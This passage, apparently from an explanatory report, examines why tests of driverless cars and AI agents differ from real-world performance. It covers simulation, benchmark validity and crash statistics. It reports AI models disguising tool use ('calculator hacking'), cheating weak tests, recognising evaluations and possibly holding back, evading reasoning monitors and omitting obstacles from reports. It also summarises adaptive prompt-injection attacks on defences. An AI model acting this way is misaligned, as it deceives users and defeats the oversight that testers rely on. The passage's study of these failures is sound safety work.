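The altered simulation reaches the same answer with 5,000 times fewer trips. But the weight depends on how often cut-ins really happen. If they happen on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulated trips won't reveal the error.

The method also works poorly for dangers that the tester didn't think to make more common. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million trips because of debris on the road. The 10,000 altered trips will almost certainly include no such crash, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. Statisticians still call the method unbiased because its errors cancel out over many repetitions. In the rare test where a debris crash occurs on a trip without a cut-in, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 per million.

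In a 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole streams of traffic. Their background vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do, except that a neural network occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous at a carefully chosen moment. The group had already combined naturalistic and adversarial traffic in a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*, but in the 2023 paper they count that approach among methods that work mainly for short stretches of road with few other vehicles.

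The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about 91,000 in the altered traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The researchers checked the result against 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted crash rates matched, as did the crash types, impact speeds and near misses. This is a thorough check of the statistics, but it compares one simulation with another, so "unbiased" here means faithful to the simulated traffic, which may still differ from real traffic.

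Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan, with virtual vehicles around it. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each track with ordinary traffic. No one could drive 20 million runs to check this, so the evidence for these larger speed-ups is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up in simulation.

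The tests also left out much of what makes driving hard. The paper cites a scheme that divides a driving scene into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The study mainly varied road geometry and moving objects. The floodwater, road works and school-bus signals in Waymo's recalls belong mostly to the other four layers.

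### Comparing a simulation with the real thing

A simulator that is easier than reality can give engineers false confidence, and one that is harder or simply wrong can make them waste time on failures that would never happen on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them combined different kinds of measurement, such as how realistic the sensor data were and how the car behaved, and even those didn't necessarily establish which differences change a test's result. A simulated street may have the wrong shade of tarmac without affecting the car at all, or look perfect to a person and still cause errors in the car's software.

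The most direct way to check whether a substitute matches real use is to run the same test in several set-ups. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this using a model car with a camera and a depth sensor. They built two indoor tracks with obstacles, made digital copies of both, and ran hundreds of matched tests in four set-ups.

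| Set-up | The car's motion | What the sensors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated images |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated images |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real images with simulated objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real images |

In a study of a model car driven indoors, pure simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Using a physical car fixed much of that, but some failures still differed from those in the real world. The simulated images caused more of the disagreement with real-world results than the simulated motion did, and only mixed reality reproduced the real failures. The exact results may not carry over to a taxi in traffic, but the study gives a reason to doubt track tests in which a real car relies entirely on simulated images.

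*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a similar comparison with full-size cars by Daza and colleagues, who ran the same control software on a real road and in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They compared the steering, the sideways acceleration and the distance from the intended path. The paper itself argues that a simulator with the right amount of rainfall can still be a poor test if the rain doesn't affect the car's sensors as real rain does.

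Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, tests its simulator by copying a recorded moment from a real drive into it, letting the simulated truck drive on from there, and measuring how far its path diverges from the real one (Transport Topics, *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*). The company puts its simulator's realism at 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, argued in Tech Brew (2025) that if the paths match in enough situations, simulation can replace much of the driving on real roads.

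Comparing real events with their simulated versions in matched pairs tests a simulator better than comparing averages. Waabi points out that similar overall distributions of speed or hard braking don't show that a simulator can expose a particular weakness. A simulated truck might brake too hard on wet roads and too gently on dry ones and still have the right average. But a matched pair needs a real event, and developers can't stage serious crashes, which are the events they most need to simulate. A simulator's high score on ordinary driving is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it simulates emergencies.

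Waymo accepted the same standard in *Simulation City* (2021), which required events in simulation to predict those in the real world. Its newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, learned from a huge video collection and generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the time of day or add snow with a typed request, change the route of a recorded drive, or convert dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo told Axios that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but its own account of the simulator gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how well the simulator predicts real driving. Wayve, a British developer, has also announced a world model, according to Transport Topics.

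In February 2026, Waymo published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, but it still had to recall its cars over floodwater that May. Being able to simulate a flood doesn't mean the car has been tested in the kinds of flood it will meet.

Learned simulators can also produce scenes that look dangerous only because of generation errors. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a coverage measure that penalizes these errors, so a developer can't raise the score by generating more of them.

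### Simulated customers and broken tools

An agent's sandbox is in some ways easier to build than a virtual city. A copy of a shop's database can behave exactly like the original, and the tester can reset it after every run. The tester can also break the tools on purpose, as Rabanser and colleagues did. To predict performance in real use, the tester then has to reweight the results by how often faults occur there, as with the cut-ins. If an agent completes 95% of tasks when its tools work and 70% when one fails, it will complete 90% in a test with faults in 20% of tasks, but 94.5% in a real service with faults in 2%.

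The customer is the hardest part of an agent's surroundings to simulate. Most testers instruct a second language model to play the role, for example as someone with a broken kettle and an order number. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

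The simulated customers were unrealistically helpful. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. In a small trial, the researchers instructed a model to act more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but it resembled people less overall.

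*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that testing with a simulated customer can make an agent look worse as well as better than it is with real people. The study used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with the simulated customer. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% on average. The rate with participants in the United States was close to that, at 45.2%, but the agent completed 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation and only 39% of those on which it had succeeded three times in five. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since an agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck, but it doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

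Replacing only the model that simulated the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points on the full set of retail tasks. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers were a worse guide to the second group. A company that tested only in simulation would probably have missed this.

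Simulated customers can still help a company choose between versions of an agent. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tested this on an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four released versions. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the other two. The real and simulated failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote too much, keeping to 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers.

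The live results are more persuasive. Nubank used simulation to develop a broader card agent, then assigned real customers to either the old agent or the new one. The new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. The bank then tested 29 configurations with other language models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and the model it chose raised that share by another 8.8 points. But Alcobaça and colleagues report no live tests of versions that failed the screening, so we can't tell how many good ones the bank rejected. The simulator also made up the responses of any tool that could change a customer's account, so it could test whether the agent asked to cancel the right card, but not whether the bank's systems would have cancelled it.

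### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has millions of users can test a new model on real conversations instead of inventing customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often in the test as in real use. After the release, OpenAI can compare the test's forecast with what happened.

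Across several releases, the researchers looked at misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half. Where a comparison was possible, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviours are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is when a company most needs a warning.

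The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real service, more than to changes in what users asked. If the test set-up had copied the service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

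Copying the service is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on OpenAI's internal coding work. They gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. It could then reproduce faults from the original run, such as a brief service outage. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without those aids, the figure was only 11.6%. However, whether a simulation looks real to a language model is a weaker test than whether it predicts failures correctly.

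OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before a release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Outsiders don't have access to the company's conversations, but Williams and colleagues got useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data.

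### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which they never occur. Even when a reply doesn't show a behaviour, the query had some probability of producing it. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output or by running the query many times. They then estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

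The estimate relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If p is a query's probability of producing the behaviour, its score is

score = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of data, the highest score among n queries rises roughly linearly with ln n. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

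| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

Small risks can also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

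In tests of harmful requests, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model may act differently as an agent than its answers suggest.

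A factor of ten can separate a risk that will probably appear in the first week from one that may never appear. The bigger problem is that the forecast holds only if future queries resemble the test queries. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a better model. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a popular service may handle billions. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but its unseen set was little more than twice the size of its test set.

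The method is harder to use on agents. A tester can use a model's output probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular sentence with little computation. But a wrong refund may result from a dozen steps and many different wordings, so the tester has to run the whole task many times. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually not appear in 500 runs.

An alternative is to search directly for the worst prompt, but Jones and colleagues point out that this has the same weaknesses as falsification for cars. It can find failures too rare to matter, and it can miss common ones by changing the wrong part of the prompt. The researchers suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people actually send. That would reduce the risk of testing on the wrong queries, but only after the system is already in use.

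## Why results in the laboratory do not carry over

Performance measured in the laboratory can differ from performance in real use for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy. For example, a forecast based on test queries goes wrong if users send different queries.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of a company's automatic tests. Experienced staff look at the same work and accept only 60% of it. The agent then starts on real requests, which are harder than the test cases, and the staff accept 45%. The gap of 35 points splits into two parts:

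measured − actual = (automatic score − staff score on test tasks) + (staff score on test tasks − staff score on real tasks)

The automatic test scores the wrong thing, which accounts for 20 points. The other 15 come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Better grading would remove only the first 20 points, because removing the other 15 requires more realistic test cases. The sum is also correct only if the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use, and nothing changes in between. But an agent may recognize a test and behave differently, and its developer may update it a week later.

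### When the conditions change

Statisticians distinguish several kinds of distribution shift by what changes between the test and real use.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, but not the right response to it | A car trained mostly in sunshine meets fog. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian |
| Label shift | How often each right response occurs | A fraud filter tested on many fraudulent requests moves to a shop that gets few |
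| Concept shift | The right response to the same input | An airline changes its rules, so an agent should now refuse a refund it would have granted in May |

Label shift, a change in how common each kind of case is, can make a system less reliable in use than in testing, even if it recognises each kind as well as before. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fraudulent refund requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one test request in ten is fraudulent, 91% of the filter's alarms are correct. In a shop where one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, only 8% are correct. Staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one will probably stop checking them.

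A developer who knows how often each situation now occurs can correct for the change in frequency by reweighting the test results. Reweighting can't help with situations the test never included, or with concept shift, where the correct answer for the same situation has changed.

Weather is a physical case of covariate shift. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues tested standard neural networks that find objects in photographs. They added fog, snow, frost, blur and other damage to the photographs, 15 kinds in all, each at five strengths. The objects stayed in the same places, but the networks kept only 30% to 60% of their original scores. On street scenes, mostly from German cities, one widely used network kept about a third.

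The researchers then retrained the networks on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. The networks performed much better on the damaged images, although the repainted ones contained no added fog or snow. A likely reason is that the original networks had relied on fine texture, which bad weather disturbs, while training on repainted images forced them to use shape. Networks learn whatever features work on the training data, and a developer may not find out which ones a network uses until the conditions change.

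Nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the scores on clear images, so a developer has to test in the new conditions or keep the car out of them, as Waymo does with snow. The figures don't apply directly to a modern driverless taxi, however. The researchers added the weather with software, whereas a taxi's developers have trained it on real rain and given it radar and lidar as well as cameras. Missing a pedestrian in one image also doesn't mean the car will hit them, because it takes many images a second.

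### When the test scores the wrong thing

A benchmark is valid if its score measures what people think it measures. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly for programming, where most benchmarks run the agent's code against automated tests. A company that wants to use the code also cares whether other programmers can read and maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with a full review. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed its work on 15 of the tasks and judged that none of it was ready to use.

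Four of those 15 attempts had passed every automatic test. Only one had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took. The agent had therefore done useful work, but a score that counted those attempts as finished was wrong. Both projects have stricter standards than most, and METR's staff, not the projects' developers, made the judgments.

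METR addressed the last problem in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests, some for poor style and others because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

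The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To account for this inconsistency among reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. The result is a reason not to read a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real problems".

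Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

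The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little left to measure. Some of the remaining progress probably came from memorization. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which had been public on the web for years. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on a later software version's release notes, which named the option the tests required.

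In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an agent-assisted review found 27% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 34%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. Even if they passed every sound task, they must also have passed broken tasks amounting to between 8% and 14% of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

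An agent can also exploit a weak test by satisfying the scorer without doing the task. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR found cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. Automatic tests do not suit every kind of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments.

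Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, measured the maintainer's decision directly. Their company, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a harder version of FrontierCode in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are as informal as a colleague's, and the agent has to work out what they leave out. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix it in both places.

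| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on the older version of the benchmark to 28 on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. A company that had picked SWE-2 based on the older scores might have been disappointed with how it handled vaguely worded work. However, the drop is not only due to stricter standards, because the new tasks are also larger.

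Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, at 49.1% (Mynavi News, *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% (The Geek, *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.1 had scored 32.4%, so progress is fast even on this harder measure.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is its average mark, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted share of the available points. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 49.1% of the solutions must have met all the essential requirements, and the true share is probably higher. But a maintainer might still object to something the criteria don't cover.

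### People and attackers who respond

Drivers on a test track follow a script, but drivers on a public road learn how driverless cars behave and adjust to them. If the cars always leave a generous gap, some drivers will start cutting into it, and the cars will then meet more cut-ins than any earlier recording of traffic contains. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to make a similar argument about pedestrians, who usually hesitate to step out because a driver may be distracted or aggressive. If they know that a car will stop, they can cross whenever they like. This is a prediction from a model rather than a measurement, but it points to a flaw in any test that treats other people's behaviour as fixed, because the car's own caution changes how they behave.

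Users of online assistants adapt too. They give short instructions to an assistant that usually understands them, and they give harder tasks to a better model. OpenAI measures how much this change in requests matters by comparing two forecasts of a new model's behaviour, one from conversations before its release and one from conversations after it. Using the most recent conversations before a release reduces the error, but those conversations cannot include requests that people make only because the new model exists.

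Developers often test a defence against prompt injection (instructions planted in web pages and other text that an agent reads) on a fixed list of attacks and report how many it blocks. Real attackers search for weaknesses, and one who sees an attempt fail can change the wording and try again. Even a defence that blocks 99% of independent attempts will probably let at least one through if the attacker makes 100. An attacker who finds wording that works can then use it on every copy of the agent.

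In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, the reported success rate of attacks was near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but a determined opponent would choose different ones.

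### Systems that recognize a test

A system that can recognize a test may behave differently during it, so copying the real task in the laboratory is not enough. Engineers who test bridges or brakes only need to copy the physical conditions well enough, because they assume that a bridge, for example, bends as much under a test truck as under any other truck of the same weight.

Laboratory results can mislead if a system behaves differently when it is being tested, and even ordinary software can do this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending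 it, because its training includes text about AI testing and exercises that look like tests.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from each category, and asked models to classify them. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models were also good at identifying a test's purpose.

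That experiment showed that models can recognize a test, but a model might do so only when asked, or might recognize the test and behave as usual. However, OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced results in tests of whether models behave as intended, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate can be far too low. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it believes the task is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 95% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.05%, one-twentieth of the rate in real use. Running more of the same tests makes this figure more precise but does not correct it, so the confidence level given by the usual reliability formulas does not apply to real use.

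Newer models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found more of these signs than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together these findings are a problem because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it suspects a test. If the signs become rarer in a future model, testers won't know whether it has stopped noticing tests or just stopped mentioning them. Mynavi News reports a similar rise in Claude Fable 5.2, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to check.

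Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The company told readers to weigh the good results together with the findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

Testers can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real usage. Invented tests often contain clues such as tidy instructions, made-up company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. When OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model, most of those clues disappear because real users wrote the messages. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real or as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of the tasks in traditional benchmarks such as SWE-bench. The model also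 mentioned a test or reasoned about oversight almost equally often in replayed and real conversations.

This is good evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests to that model. It is less reassuring about rare and serious misbehaviour, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to copy secret files or switch off a monitor, so testers still have to invent such situations, and these are the ones a model is most likely to recognize as tests. The method also relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, which becomes less useful if models learn to hide their intentions.

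### Changes after testing

A test result describes the version of a system that was tested, and a later version may perform differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. The June version may have been no worse at programming, and a programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but nine in ten answers would have failed in software that ran them automatically.

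Updates can also bring new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser tool to do sums and disguised what it was doing. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Replaying old conversations with the new model would have exposed it before release, even though it hadn't occurred in those conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports, according to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes. It was also easier to persuade to ignore its safety rules, so OpenAI adjusted which requests it refuses.

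An agent's surroundings can change while the model stays the same. A payment service might start to expect amounts in cents instead of dollars, so an agent that still enters "45" for a $45 refund would send the customer 45 cents. If an agent depends on 30 outside services and each makes one such change every two years, it faces 15 a year. The world beyond these services changes too, as cities redraw junctions, airlines rewrite fare rules, and fraudsters drop tricks that have stopped working.

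A company can limit this drift by keeping the same version of the model and repeating its tests before it accepts a new one. Comparing results task by task shows which customers an update would hurt. But keeping an old model delays security fixes, and tools and fare rules can still change, so the company also has to repeat some tests on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing itself. When the fare rules change, it has to update the answer key, or an agent that correctly follows the new rules will appear to be getting worse.

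### When tests understate a system

Laboratory results can also be too low, as defenders of AI systems point out. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found problems in which the tests checked for more than the task described. In one, the description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

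Small budgets also hold agents back in tests. Programming benchmarks often allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for work that would take a person weeks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, allows far more. Its agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, while a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. With a $10 limit, the attempt would have counted as a failure. However, the models may have seen some of the original programs in training, so memory could account for part of the result.

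The lack of feedback probably lowered agents' scores in METR's code reviews. With comments such as "you forgot the documentation", the agents might have made several rejected changes acceptable. METR's 2025 agent also ran in a basic program with few tools, and METR doesn't treat its result as the best the model could do.

A model that recognizes a test may do worse on purpose, so a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the model was trying. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of dangerous biological knowledge, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements on its own tests. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized OpenAI's tests and held back. That is a guess, and the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

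Safety features can lower scores as well. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards flagged some test tasks as risky. Evaluators who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface then got a refusal. They could score the task as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, try it. Counting refusals as failures understates what Fable 5 can do, but it is the right choice for a customer whose ordinary work would trigger the same refusals.

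## Is safer than a human driver enough?

The most direct evidence about an autonomous vehicle is its record on public roads, because laboratory results can be too high or too low. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver inside. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury.

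It is tempting to conclude that the cars are trustworthy, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The comparison counts crashes in the same way for the cars and for human drivers.
2. The cars and the human drivers face similar roads and conditions.
3. The human drivers in the comparison are the right ones to compare with.
4. The crash rate so far will continue.

### Two comparisons

Waymo's published percentages and differences imply the following counts.

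| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The 95% figure is imprecise because it rests on only three serious crashes. If the figure for human drivers is exact, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, which is still very large. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

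Waymo publishes the data behind these figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison by a different method. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

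The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for its mileage data. Companies have to report their crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteered its mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers found 41 comparable driverless crashes by Cruise, a former rival, but couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage.

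### Counting the same crashes

Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many of these crashes still go unreported, including about a third of those that injure someone. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact to NHTSA. One report, for example, was about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

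The IIHS researchers dealt with this by discarding minor crashes. They started with 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without an actual crash. That left 736 with a usable description. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's fame. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

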